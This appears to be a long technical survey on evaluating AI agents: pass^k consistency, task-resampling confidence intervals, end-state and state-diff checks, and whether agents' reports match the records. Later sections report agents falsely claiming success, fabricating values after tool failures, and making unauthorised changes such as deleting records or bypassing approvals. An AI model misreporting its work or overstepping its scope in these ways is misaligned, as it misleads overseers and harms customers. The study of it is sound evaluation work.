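Real agents fall somewhere in between. In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of their retail tasks but had a pass^8 of only about 25%. That steep drop was a good reason to use the new metric. But if GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have been dependable on some of them.

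### Twenty runs of 507 tasks

ThinkingBox-Bench has enough repeats to show where current models fall between these extremes. Li and colleagues split its 507 tasks almost evenly among retail, travel, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support, and a consultancy's IT and HR support. They ran each model 20 times on every task, or 10,140 runs per model, and started each run with a fresh copy of the records. A run succeeds only if it passes every check, and the main check compares the final records with the expected ones. Technical errors count as failures.

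| Model | One run | All 20 runs (pass^20) | At least one of 20 (pass@20) | Tasks always passed | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 79.09% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 30.62% | 91.12% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% | 71.01% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 93.89% | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% | 89.35% | 38 | 54 |

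GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ in the same way as the two imaginary agents. Their success rates are less than a percentage point apart, but GPT-6 Astra got the same verdict in all 20 runs on 75% of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on only 20%. Kimi-K3 solved nearly every task at least once, but very few in all 20 runs.

A model can be consistent by failing the same task on every trial. Claude Opus 5 never passed 106 tasks. Faulty checks could explain some of those, since a check that wrongly rejects good work produces the same failures as a task that is too hard. But Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 tasks at least once, including at least 75 of the 106 that Opus 5 failed every time.

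For pass^20, Li and colleagues chose the biased estimate (*c*/*n*)^k, where *c* is the number of passes in *n* runs. With 20 runs and *k* = 20, the unbiased formula is the share of tasks that the model passed every time. They avoided it because it scores a task 0 when *c* is below *k*, and so barely separates weak models. Under the biased estimate, a task with 19 passes adds 0.36 instead of 0. With the unbiased formula, Kimi-K3 falls from 17.60% to 13.4% and Qwen3.8-27B from 10.93% to 7.5%. Opus 5 stays at 47.5%, so either it had almost no near-perfect tasks or its figure already comes from the unbiased formula. It is safer to compare models by the number of tasks they always passed.

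Some of the variation also comes from the simulated user, which sometimes gives made-up information. Li and colleagues used two language models to check 19,390 of its replies. The models flagged 6.3% as unsupported or contradictory, but human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of the flagged replies. The simulated user is always cooperative, so real customers might produce more variation than these figures show.

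The pattern also appears outside business records. Koc and colleagues ran 19 models in up to five harnesses on their everyday tasks, three times per setting. On average, 42.9% of single runs passed. At least one run passed in 59.9% of the groups of three, and all three passed in 26.5%. A language model graded 90 of the 100 tasks, and it agreed with human graders on 89.9% of a sample of individual checks. A grader that makes random errors lowers pass^k even if the agent does the same thing each time.

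### Why the interval should resample tasks

Even 10,140 runs may not measure a success rate very precisely. Treating them as independent gives Claude Opus 5 a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 points either side of 66.5%. The interval that Li and colleagues report is about four times as wide, from 62.78% to 70.20%.

Twenty runs of one task share a goal, a set of records and whatever makes the task easy or hard, so they are not twenty independent pieces of evidence about what an agent can do. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) examines whether a model that beats another on a benchmark is really better or just got lucky in the choice of questions. Running the same questions more times can't rule out that kind of luck.

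There are two sources of chance here, and the variance of the success rate has a term for each:

variance = (variance of the true pass rates between tasks + average variance from the runs within a task) / number of tasks

Extra runs shrink only the second term. If the imaginary agent that always solves the same six of ten tasks runs each task 20 times, treating all 200 runs as independent gives a standard error of 3.5 points. But every run of a task has the same result, so the second term is zero, the tester has only ten independent observations, and the standard error is about 15.5 points. For the agent with a 0.6 chance on every task, 3.5 points is correct, but a tester doesn't know in advance which kind of agent they are testing.

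Resampling whole tasks handles both cases. The tester draws 507 tasks at random from the 507, allowing repeats, keeps all 20 runs of each task drawn, and computes the success rate. After doing this thousands of times, the tester takes the range that contains the middle 95% of those rates. *ClawsBench* uses this method because scores from runs of the same task had a correlation of 0.48 in a pilot. At that correlation, 20 runs of one task give about as much information about the overall success rate as one run each of two different tasks. With a fixed budget, adding tasks is therefore usually better than adding runs per task, unless the aim is to measure consistency.

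Testing two agents on the same tasks makes the comparison fairer, because neither can benefit from drawing easier ones. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) used this method to compare two runs of an unchanged agent, three days apart, on retail tasks from a successor to τ-bench. The measured difference was zero, but the interval ran from −6.98 to +7.27 points. The 1.1-point difference between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 on ThinkingBox-Bench is therefore very weak evidence that either is better. But if a company's agent will only ever do the ten jobs in the test, the choice of jobs adds no uncertainty, and only the variation between runs matters.

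### Are agents becoming more consistent?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) tried to measure consistency separately from success. They ran 15 models five times each on 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. They defined outcome consistency on a task with pass rate *p* as (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails and 0 if it passes half the time. The first imaginary agent would score 1 and the second 0.04.

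Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy climbed but an overall reliability score improved only slightly. That score also covers robustness to changes such as rephrased requests, and how well an agent predicts its own failures. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, the group's online summary, adds that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a task and vary more in which one they use.

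This is good evidence that consistency doesn't automatically improve with accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about today's agents. The study used only 26 customer-service tasks and one harness per benchmark, and its newest models were of the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. On ThinkingBox-Bench, GPT-5.4 got the same verdict in all 20 runs on 34% of tasks, compared with 75% for the later GPT-6 Astra, which had a lower success rate. Consistency can therefore differ a lot between models, and it doesn't always change in step with accuracy.

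### Which measure to use

Pass@k is the right measure when somebody can easily pick out a good attempt. For example, a programmer can run a test suite on ten patches and keep the one that works. Developers can also use pass@k to see what a model might learn to do dependably. Qwen3.8-27B had a pass@20 of 89%. After Li and colleagues trained it on separate tasks, with the checker's result as the reward, its single-run success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%.

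For a refund, pass^k is more informative than pass@k, which is close to meaningless. The shop has no answer key for identifying the right attempt among twenty, and by then it may have paid the customer several times. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, where a person reviews the agent's output before it takes effect, from automation, where nobody does. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, but they would not accept it as an autonomous system.

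Pass^k is easy to over-interpret because it describes repeats of one task, and a shop's next twenty customers will probably want different things. If their requests are a random mix of the ten imaginary tasks, both imaginary agents will fail about eight of the twenty. The consistent agent is still more valuable because the shop can learn which six kinds of request to give it and send the other four to people, which isn't possible with the inconsistent agent.

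With a high *k*, pass^*k* mostly counts tasks on which the agent is nearly perfect. An agent with a 99% chance of passing a task has a pass^20 of 82% on it, but an agent with a 95% chance has a pass^20 of only 36%. Even if an agent passes all 20 trials, its true failure rate could still be almost 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A shop that handles thousands of refunds a week would need far more than 20 runs to know whether its agent fails once in a hundred times or once in ten thousand.

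## Verified end-state checks

A verified end-state check compares the environment after a run with what the task required. It doesn't use the agent's account of its work. In the refund task, it checks for $40 on the customer's card instead of "$40" in the reply.

### From reset to verdict

The check has six steps:

1. Reset the environment to a known starting state. For the refund task, this is a database with a delivered lamp, an unshipped desk and no refund.
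2. Isolate the run, so that no other run can read or change its copy of the records.
3. Let the agent act until the run stops.
4. Read the end state through a channel that the agent doesn't control.
5. Compare the end state with the requirements.
6. Return a verdict.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) applies these steps to four office services: Slack for messages, Box for files, Linear for project tracking and Google Calendar. A tester can't reset the real Slack, so *Agent-Diff* uses replicas of the services that keep their data in an ordinary database. For each run, the test software creates a private copy of the tables and fills it with the same rows. The agent writes short programs that send requests to what look like the services' usual addresses, and the software redirects them to the replica. The test software copies every table just before and after the agent works,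 compares the two copies, and then deletes the private tables.

The environment can also be a whole computer. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets 369 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose complete state can be saved as a snapshot and restored later. A separate snapshot for each task would take up gigabytes each time, so the software restores a shared snapshot, downloads the task's files and opens the right programs. The agent then starts in the middle of somebody's work. *OS-Omni* (2026) extends resetting to other devices. It restores virtual machines for Windows and Linux, clones them for macOS, resets an emulator for Android and loads a prepared simulator for iOS.

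The fourth step is to read the end state, and the checker has to do this at the right time and cover everything relevant. In OSWorld, the agent's work may still be in an open program, so some scripts save files or reopen programs first. This helps the checker find the work, but if saving was part of the task, it could also hide the agent's failure to save. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) checks user roles, permissions and settings as well as the data, because an agent can do serious damage there without changing any customer records.

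### Why leaks between runs spoil the result

Suppose a tester runs the refund task twice without resetting the database, and the first agent refunds the lamp. If the second agent does nothing, it still passes a check that looks only for a refund, because the first agent's refund is still in the database. If the second agent tries to issue the refund, the tool might refuse and the agent might hand the customer to a colleague, although it could have done the task from a clean start. If two runs share a database at the same time and one agent cancels a desk order, the cancellation looks like the other agent's mistake.

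Leaks also invalidate pass@k and pass^k, which measure repeated attempts from the same starting point. If one success makes every later run pass, those runs don't measure consistency. In ThinkingBox, Li and colleagues therefore never let two attempts share database rows, stored tool results or side effects.

A checker can overwrite the end state it is meant to check. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes this happening with τ-bench, which works out the correct end state by running a reference solution in the same environment the agent used. τ-bench records the agent's result first, so the score it returns is unaffected, but it never restores the agent's database. Chen's own software rescored each conversation after it had ended, so it read the reference solution's records instead of the agent's.

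Over 4,320 conversations, the measured success rate was 94.3%. When Chen replayed the agents' recorded tool calls on clean databases, it fell to 65.5%. Each agent's score dropped by 24 to 34 points, and a different agent came first. τ²-bench, a successor, avoids the leak by replaying both the agent's actions and the reference solution in newly built environments.

### Targeted assertions

The simplest way to compare the end state with the requirements is to name the fields that matter and the values they should have. If *s*₁ is the end state, each *f* reads one field and each *v* is a required value, then:

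pass if *f*₁(*s*₁) = *v*₁ and *f*₂(*s*₁) = *v*₂ and … and *f*ₘ(*s*₁) = *v*ₘ

For the refund task, the tester might assert that the lamp's status is "returned" and that a $40 refund went to the original card. This check passes whenever all of these values are correct, even if something else has changed, and fails otherwise.

OSWorld's checks are more varied, but many work similarly. Each task has its own script, and the scripts draw on 134 evaluation functions. For a task that asks the agent to delete Amazon's cookies, the script fetches the browser's cookie data and looks for any from Amazon. For a task that produces a table, it retrieves the file and checks that its contents are correct. A script that looked only for Amazon's cookies would also pass an agent that deleted every site's cookies and logged the user out everywhere. Comparing the whole disk would catch this, but a running desktop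 constantly changes its own logs and temporary files, so the tester would have to separate those changes from the agent's.

Even when a check needs only a few fields, reading them can be hard. Xie and colleagues sometimes had to use reverse engineering, for example to decrypt account information in the email program Thunderbird. *OS-MAP* (2025), another desktop benchmark, also reports that finding and extracting the relevant data took substantial reverse engineering.

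### Golden-state comparison

A golden state is a complete copy of what the environment should look like at the end. The tester writes a reference solution *a*\*, replays it from the starting state *s*₀, and requires the agent's end state to match the result:

*s*\* = replay(*s*₀, *a*\*)

pass if *s*₁ = *s*\*

The agent passes only if its final database matches the expected one, but it can reach that state by any route. Wrong values, missing changes and extra changes all cause it to fail. A program can compare the two databases quickly by computing a hash of each, a short code derived from the full contents. The hashes always match if the databases are identical and almost never match otherwise.

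τ-bench uses this method, with a separate check on what the agent told the user. Yao and colleagues define the reward for a run as:

*r* = *r*_action × *r*_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal database, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. Each is otherwise 0, so a run must pass both checks. In one task, a customer returns a water bottle and wants to know how much two options would save. The database must show that return and no other change, and the agent's messages must contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64".

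Pysklo and colleagues write that τ-bench doesn't check whether unrelated records changed. Their claim appears to be mistaken, since an unrelated change would make the final database differ from the goal state.

A golden state only works if the task has exactly one right outcome. If the customer's instructions don't specify a payment method, the simulated customer may choose different cards in different runs, and a correct refund fails if the card differs from the one in the golden state. To find such underspecified tasks, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and examined every task with a low success rate. Li and colleagues excluded workflows with several defensible resolutions from ThinkingBox-Bench. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent still fails on ThinkingBox-Bench if it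 makes the right decision but records it with non-standard field values.

ThinkingBox also reports how the two databases differ, field by field. This helps developers because a hash shows only that they differ. The report may list a wrong value in the right record, a missing row or a duplicate ticket.

Timestamps need special treatment because two correct runs can issue the same refund at different times. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) replayed tasks from the same starting records and found that only the timestamp columns varied. Testers can exclude these columns from the comparison.

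### State diffs

A state diff lists every difference between the starting state and the end state. The tester specifies the required changes and forbids all others, apart from harmless ones such as timestamps. If *R* is the set of required changes and *I* the set of changes to ignore, then:

Δ = diff(*s*₀, *s*₁)

pass if *R* ⊆ Δ ⊆ *R* ∪ *I*

In words, everything in *R* must have happened, and nothing outside *R* and *I* may have happened. For the refund task, *R* contains two changes: the lamp's status goes from "delivered" to "returned", and a $40 refund to the original card appears.

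When a task has exactly one right outcome, a state diff and a golden state accept the same runs. But a diff can express a requirement as a condition instead of an exact value. For example, it can accept any Slack message that contains the right date, while a golden state would accept only one exact wording.

AppWorld, a 2024 simulation of apps and people, is an earlier example of testing for collateral changes, which are changes the task didn't call for. Li and colleagues say its state-based tests detect these changes while still accepting alternative solutions.

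In Agent-Diff, each requirement names a type of change (added, deleted or updated), a table, some conditions on the fields, and the number of rows that should match. One task asks the agent to delete a misfiled copy of a document about Argentina's economic crisis and to tag the properly filed copy "Latin_America". It has two requirements:

- one deleted file whose name contains "crisis" and whose folder is the root folder;
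- one updated file whose name contains "crisis" and whose tags contain "Latin_America".

The software then looks for changes that neither the requirements nor the list of ignored fields account for. Pysklo and colleagues call this rule a closed-world invariant. For a task τ, clean(τ) is 1 if there are no such changes and 0 otherwise, which gives two measures:

- Pass(τ) = clean(τ) × (1 if every requirement holds, otherwise 0)
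- Score = the sum over tasks of clean(τ) × requirements met, divided by the total number of requirements

An agent that meets eight of ten requirements therefore gets 8 out of 10 towards the score, but it gets 0 if it also deletes an unrelated file. This is a sensible form of partial credit because an agent that doesn't finish still gets credit for what it completed, unless it does damage.

A diff can still miss a change that the agent made and then undid, because it compares the tables at only two moments. If an agent posts a confidential message in Slack and deletes it a minute later, the message may be missing from both copies of the tables, although colleagues could have read it. A diff also covers only what the tables record. The Agent-Diff replicas don't reproduce notifications, which Pysklo and colleagues consider irrelevant to the evaluation because the agent can't see them. But people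 do receive notifications, so the omission matters for some tasks.

### Scoring the six refund runs

The table applies the three designs to the refund task and adds τ-bench's combination of a golden state and a required string in the reply.

| Run | Targeted assertions | Golden state | State diff | Golden state, and "40" in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
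| C | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| D | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| E | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| F | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

B passed exact match but fails all four checks because the database contains no refund. A passes all four checks, though the SQuAD script failed it for writing "$40.00".

D passes the targeted assertions because none of them checks the desk. The tester could add an assertion that the desk is still on order, but the agent could also have changed the delivery address or refunded a second item, and nobody can list every possible mistake in advance. The golden state and the state diff catch D because they reject every change that the tester didn't allow.

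C passes all four checks even though it skipped the identity check, because that check only reads records and doesn't change the end state. If the shop had the identity tool write an entry to a log, the end state would include evidence of the identity check, and a tester could require the entry to be earlier than the refund. Li and colleagues allow for something similar in their formal description of a task, where the hidden state includes a log of events for the checks to use. Without such a log, the tester has to look at the trajectory.

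F passes every check that reads only the records but fails the string check, because "$4.0", unlike "$40.00", doesn't contain "40". The string check is loose, though, since "$400" also contains "40".

### What Agent-Diff found

Agent-Diff has 224 tasks, which need at least 5.3 requests to a service on average and up to 24. In about two-thirds of them, the agent has to look up identifiers that the user doesn't provide. Pysklo and colleagues tested nine models, running each task three times under each of three conditions: with no documentation, with documentation for the relevant service, and with documentation for all four services.

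Without documentation, DeepSeek-v3.2 passed 76% of runs, Devstral 74%, Claude Haiku 4.5 50% and Llama 4 Scout 29%. The pass rate and the score sometimes rank models differently. Grok 4.1 Fast had a higher score than Gemini 3 Flash (74.9 against 73.8) but a lower pass rate (52% against 67%). The score gives more weight to tasks with many requirements and gives credit for unfinished work, so a model can outscore another while completing fewer tasks.

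The pass rates are safer than the overall scores for comparing models. Each overall score should be a weighted average of the model's scores on the four services, with the same weights for every model, but no single set of weights produces the published figures for both Qwen3-VL and Kimi K2.

Documentation for the relevant service raised the pass rate by 7.0 points on average. The score rose by only 2.4 points, which wasn't a reliable difference. The pass rate rose most on Box (14.0 points), followed by Calendar (8.4) and Linear (6.3), and barely changed on Slack. Documentation raised the score by 19.0 points on the 13 Box tasks that used Hubs, compared with 3.4 points on the other 35 Box tasks. Hubs is a new part of the service that Box opened to outside programs in July 2025, after most of the models' training data ended. A test built only on familiar services may therefore partly measure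 how well a model remembers them, even if its end-state checks are perfect.

### Measuring collateral change

Banerjee's *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, a guide from the software company Salesforce, advises engineers to write down which records must change and which must remain untouched. One of its examples is an agent that refunds the right invoice but also modifies another customer's record.

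It can be hard to say which changes the user allowed. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines collateral damage as writes outside what the user authorised, made while the agent was trying to help with a harmless request. Suppose a user asks the agent to reply to an email, but several emails fit the description, so the agent guesses and replies to one. An end-state check might pass the run because a reply was sent, even if the guess was wrong or was right only by luck. A diff lists the new message but can't show whether the user authorised it. The task designer has to specify that in advance, for example by requiring the agent to ask which email the user meant.

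Khurdi used state diffs to measure how often agents did damage in 20 customer-service and IT-support tasks. A wrong result within the task's scope counted as an ordinary failure. Damage meant an irreversible change outside that scope, including any change the agent made by bypassing a required approval. Each type of damage had a severity class, and a dollar price where the records contained one. This addresses a weakness of F1, which counts every wrong item equally. In the refund task, run D's error could be assigned the price of the desk.

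In 2,128 runs with nine models, no model did damage in every run of any task. Mistral Small damaged records in 12 of 16 runs of a task about service agreements, and deleted an agreement outside the task in 9 of them. Llama 3.3 70B also did damage in 12 of 16 runs of a task that required approval before an irreversible change. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did damage on only one of the 20 tasks, in 5 of 32 runs. A tester who ran that task once would have had an 84% chance of seeing no damage.

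These models are no longer the newest, and 20 tasks are too few to estimate how often agents do damage in general. But the result is a good reason to compute the diff on every repeated run, because a single clean run is weak evidence that an agent is safe to use on a task.

### Why unforeseen routes can pass

A checker that requires a fixed sequence of calls fails agents that do the job another way, as in the hotel booking example. Xie and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier tests that compared an agent's actions with a recorded demonstration. In the task about the misfiled document, an agent can find the two copies by searching or by listing the folders, and it can tag one file before or after deleting the other. The state diff check requires only those two changes, so the tester doesn't have to anticipate each route.

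For the same reason, an agent can recover from its mistakes. If it misspells a file name, gets an error and tries again, the failed request doesn't count against it because it changed nothing.

This freedom covers only routes that leave the same records behind. If an agent leaves a temporary file behind or adds a helpful note to a customer's ticket, a golden-state comparison or a strict diff would fail it, while targeted assertions would probably pass it. Checks that are stricter about collateral change also fail more runs for harmless extras. A strict check is better for refunds and account changes, since somebody would have to investigate any unexplained change to a customer's account. On a desktop, where a leftover file rarely matters, a strict check could fail a lot of good work.

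### Tasks without a clean end state

For some tasks, the records don't show whether the agent did well. If a customer asks which of two desks would suit a small room, the database will be the same whether the advice is good or bad. Written work leaves a file, but the file's existence is little evidence that the work is good. Kang and colleagues tested agents on APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks in investment banking, law and consulting, where the agent produces a document such as a financial analysis or a legal memo. A grader compares each document with a private list of criteria, and the run passes only if the document satisfies the grader.

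Other tasks need both a check on the records and a judgement of the response. In ThinkingBox-Bench, 30 of the 507 tasks add a yes-or-no question about the final message, such as whether the agent withheld confidential information about a hotel. A language model answers the question, and the run must also pass the database comparison. For the other 477 tasks, the content of the final message doesn't affect the verdict. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could make the right change, misreport it to the user and still pass. They accept this to keep the variability of a language model judge out of most verdicts. For simple facts such as a refund amount, though, a string check like τ-bench's would catch many of these errors without a judge.

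Tasks in which the agent should change nothing are also hard to verify from the end state. If the right response is to refuse a refund, the correct end state is the starting state, so an agent that crashed immediately would pass. OSWorld includes some tasks that can't be done and gives credit only if the agent explicitly declares them impossible. Khurdi likewise looks for specific words of refusal, so that a stalled run doesn't count as a refusal.

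Agents are hard to test on live websites because the tester can't reset the sites or read their databases, and the right answer may change from one day to the next. For questions about changing facts, such as how many citations a researcher has, OSWorld's script fetches the current value during grading and compares the agent's result with it. This doesn't help with actions like posting a comment or buying a ticket, which affect other people and may be impossible to undo.

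An agent can practise such actions safely on a replica, but the replica has to behave like the original. Pysklo and colleagues sent the same requests to their replicas and to the real services, and compared the structure of the replies. They also had a language model send faulty and unusual requests to the real services, then copied the resulting errors into the replicas. They aimed to match only the kinds of request that their tasks use, so an agent that approaches a task in an unforeseen way could fail because it makes a request that the replica doesn't support, even if the same approach would have worked on the real service.

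## Reported success compared with the recorded state

An end-state check needs an environment that the tester can reset and a description of the correct result. A company whose agent already serves customers often has neither, but has transcripts of the conversations. It can count how often the agent reports success, ask customers whether they were satisfied, or have a language model judge the transcripts. These measures take much less work than an end-state check, and several recent studies have tested how well they agree with end-state results.

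### When the agent's report is wrong

A false success is a failed run in which the agent reports that the task is done, as in run B. Run E, which ends with a handover to a colleague, is an honest failure. The handover puts the request in somebody's queue, but after run B, nobody at the shop has a reason to look at the order again until the customer complains.

Unclear tool responses can cause false reports. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) describes tests in which agents' tools failed. In 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt, the agents stated a value they didn't have or invented a reason for withholding one. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response flagged the failure. Adding one sentence to the prompt to name a failure state cut dishonest replies roughly tenfold.

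*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a report can also be wrong when the task succeeds. Run F is an example, because its report misquoted the refund. Developers have started to track errors in agents' reports. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its reports on its Claude 5 models, and OpenAI lists overclaimed success among the misaligned behaviours in coding in its report on GPT-5.6.

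### How common false success is

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench. The agents came from eight model families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In total, 1,730 runs failed the benchmark's checks.

Advani sorted these failures by applying two sets of text patterns to the agent's final message. One set matches claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "has been". The other matches admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". A failed run counts as a false success if only the first set matches, as an honest failure if only the second does, and as ambiguous otherwise.

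| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of the failed runs. False successes make up about 10% of all runs in airline and retail and 0.4% in telecom.

To validate the labels, human reviewers classified 200 of the failures before seeing the patterns' labels, and agreed with them on 91.5%. The sample left out ambiguous cases. Another weakness is that the patterns detect claims of success in failed runs, and such a claim can be true. If the agent in run D had written "Your $40 refund has been processed", the patterns would have labelled the run a false success, even though the refund was real and the run failed because of the cancelled desk.

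In telecom, the user can also act on the system and see whether a fix has worked. Advani suggests that this independent check may suppress false claims, but treats the idea as a hypothesis because telecom is the only such domain and had only 15 false successes. Wording that the patterns missed probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since the share would be only 21% even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success.

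The share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it acts, but in these runs the reasoning tended to consist of arguments that an action should have worked, not checks of whether it had.

The second part of the study uses the status that agents record instead of text patterns. In AppWorld, an agent can write "success" or "fail" to a database when it finishes. Advani used only the two agent designs that sometimes write "fail", since the other two write "success" whenever they finish. In 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agent had written "success".

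That figure leaves out 1,042 runs across the two designs that stopped without writing a status. If all of them failed, false successes were about 49% of failures. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, date from 2024 or earlier, so the AppWorld rate is weak evidence about current agents.

### Why judges missed false successes

Advani also tested whether five language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) could spot false successes by reading transcripts. Advani had each model judge whether the agent had completed the task and rate its confidence in that judgment, then combined the two answers into a suspicion score.

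AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The best result from any combination of judge and prompt was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading transcripts without the agent's final message. Checklists, turn-by-turn instructions and the full task specification didn't help much. Advani gave the specification, which the agents hadn't seen, to three of the judges.

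A much simpler classifier did better. It counts words and word pairs, gives more weight to those that appear in few transcripts, and learns from labelled runs which ones are associated with false success. On tasks absent from the training data, two versions reached AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.85.

Advani attributes this to the judges treating confident language as evidence of completion. Suspicion scores were, on average, 0.27 to 0.36 lower for runs with a confident final message than for honest failures. But this can't be the whole explanation. Hiding the final message raised Sonnet's AUROC only from 0.576 to 0.640, and hiding everything the agent had said gave at most 0.605. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, randomly showed or hid the agent's final message and didn't find the expected effect on how often judges accepted failed work. The judges in Advani's study may have been poor at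 telling from the tool calls whether the task was complete.

There are also reasons to doubt some of the comparisons with the classifier:

- **The labels favour it.** Every false success contains a claim phrase by definition, but a real success doesn't have to. Advani's controls are reassuring, though. Removing the classifier's 30 most useful words and phrases lowered its AUROC by only 0.001.
- **The test sets differ.** Advani reports that if a company reviews the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge 13%. The published precision and recall imply that false successes were about 7% of the classifier's test runs but about 45% of the judge's. With that many false successes, even a perfect judge could find only about 22% of them by flagging 10% of runs.
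- **The AppWorld test asks a different question.** The best judge scored 0.54 there and the classifier 0.95, but both groups of runs had failed. A perfect judge would answer "not completed" every time and score 0.5.

The main τ²-bench comparison, 0.83 against 0.64, still holds despite these objections, but only for judges that are now old. The classifier can't replace end-state checks, because it was trained on their results. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.7. A shop would need labelled runs from its own domain to train one.

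### What a satisfied customer tells you

Before releasing a new version of an agent, companies often have simulated customers talk to it and a language model score the conversations. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared such scores with τ²-bench's results for about 3,700 retail and airline conversations, using 25 configurations of models from six providers.

One model, acting as an operations supervisor, scored each conversation from 1 to 7. It received the task and the tool calls, and its instructions prioritized following policy and resolving the task. Another model, acting as an ordinary shopper, received only the spoken messages and rated how the conversation felt. Three people also rated a separate sample of 150 conversations from the customer's point of view.

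| Rater | Failure rate, all conversations | Failure rate, conversations rated satisfactory | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 57.3% | 57.5% | 0.44 |
| Model as shopper | 40.2% | 32.7% | 0.49 |
| Model as supervisor | 40.2% | 20.0% | 0.73 |

The people's satisfaction ratings didn't help predict success. In one retail case, a customer asked the agent to change all pending T-shirt orders to a purple, small, v-neck shirt. The agent reported that "both modifications" were complete, but it had left one of the pending orders unchanged. The supervisor and shopper models each rated their satisfaction 7 out of 7, and the people gave 5.5. Twelve of the 13 required tool calls were correct, so even a judge who could see the calls had to notice that one was missing.

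The researchers also deliberately impaired some versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They cut one off after a few steps, and it completed none of its tasks. Raters still gave it an average of 4.6 out of 7, about the same as the highest-rated working version.

The human result is less certain than it looks because the panel was satisfied with only 40 conversations. Of these, 23 had failed, so the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 42% to 71%. The raters were also instructed to judge "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics". Real customers who check their bank accounts a week later have much better evidence of whether the agent succeeded, so surveying them then might predict success better than these ratings did.

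The supervisor model was useful for comparing agents with very different abilities. Its ranking of the 25 configurations correlated at 0.94 with the ranking by task success. But when two configurations' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, it ranked the worse one higher in 31% of pairs, compared with 0.9% of the other pairs. Some of those errors may come from noise in the success rates, which had standard errors of three to six points. The errors still matter because a company choosing between two versions of its agent is usually comparing ones with similar success rates.

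Li found a related problem in public customer-service runs from the original τ-bench, where one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's check ignores. On coding tasks, judges accepted a larger share of failed patches from more capable agents, perhaps because those agents' mistakes look more plausible. A judge that was accurate on one agent may therefore accept too many failures from a more capable one.

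### Judges, scripts and experts

The benchmark's own check, which has been the reference so far, can also be wrong. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) instead had experts label 1,302 runs by web agents, then compared these labels with those from 12 language model judges and the benchmarks' usual scripts. A second expert agreed with the first on 89.3% of the runs they both labelled.

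No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs that each judge passed were failures. GPT-4o, the judge with the highest precision, had a recall of 83.1%. The scripts had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of 55.9%, so they rejected 44.1% of the runs that the experts considered successful. One script failed an agent for answering a question about national parks in a full sentence instead of writing only "Acadia National Park".

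On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, these errors led to quite different success rates:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overestimated the agents' success rates, while the scripts underestimated them. Both also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts scored Qwen2.5-VL nine points lower.

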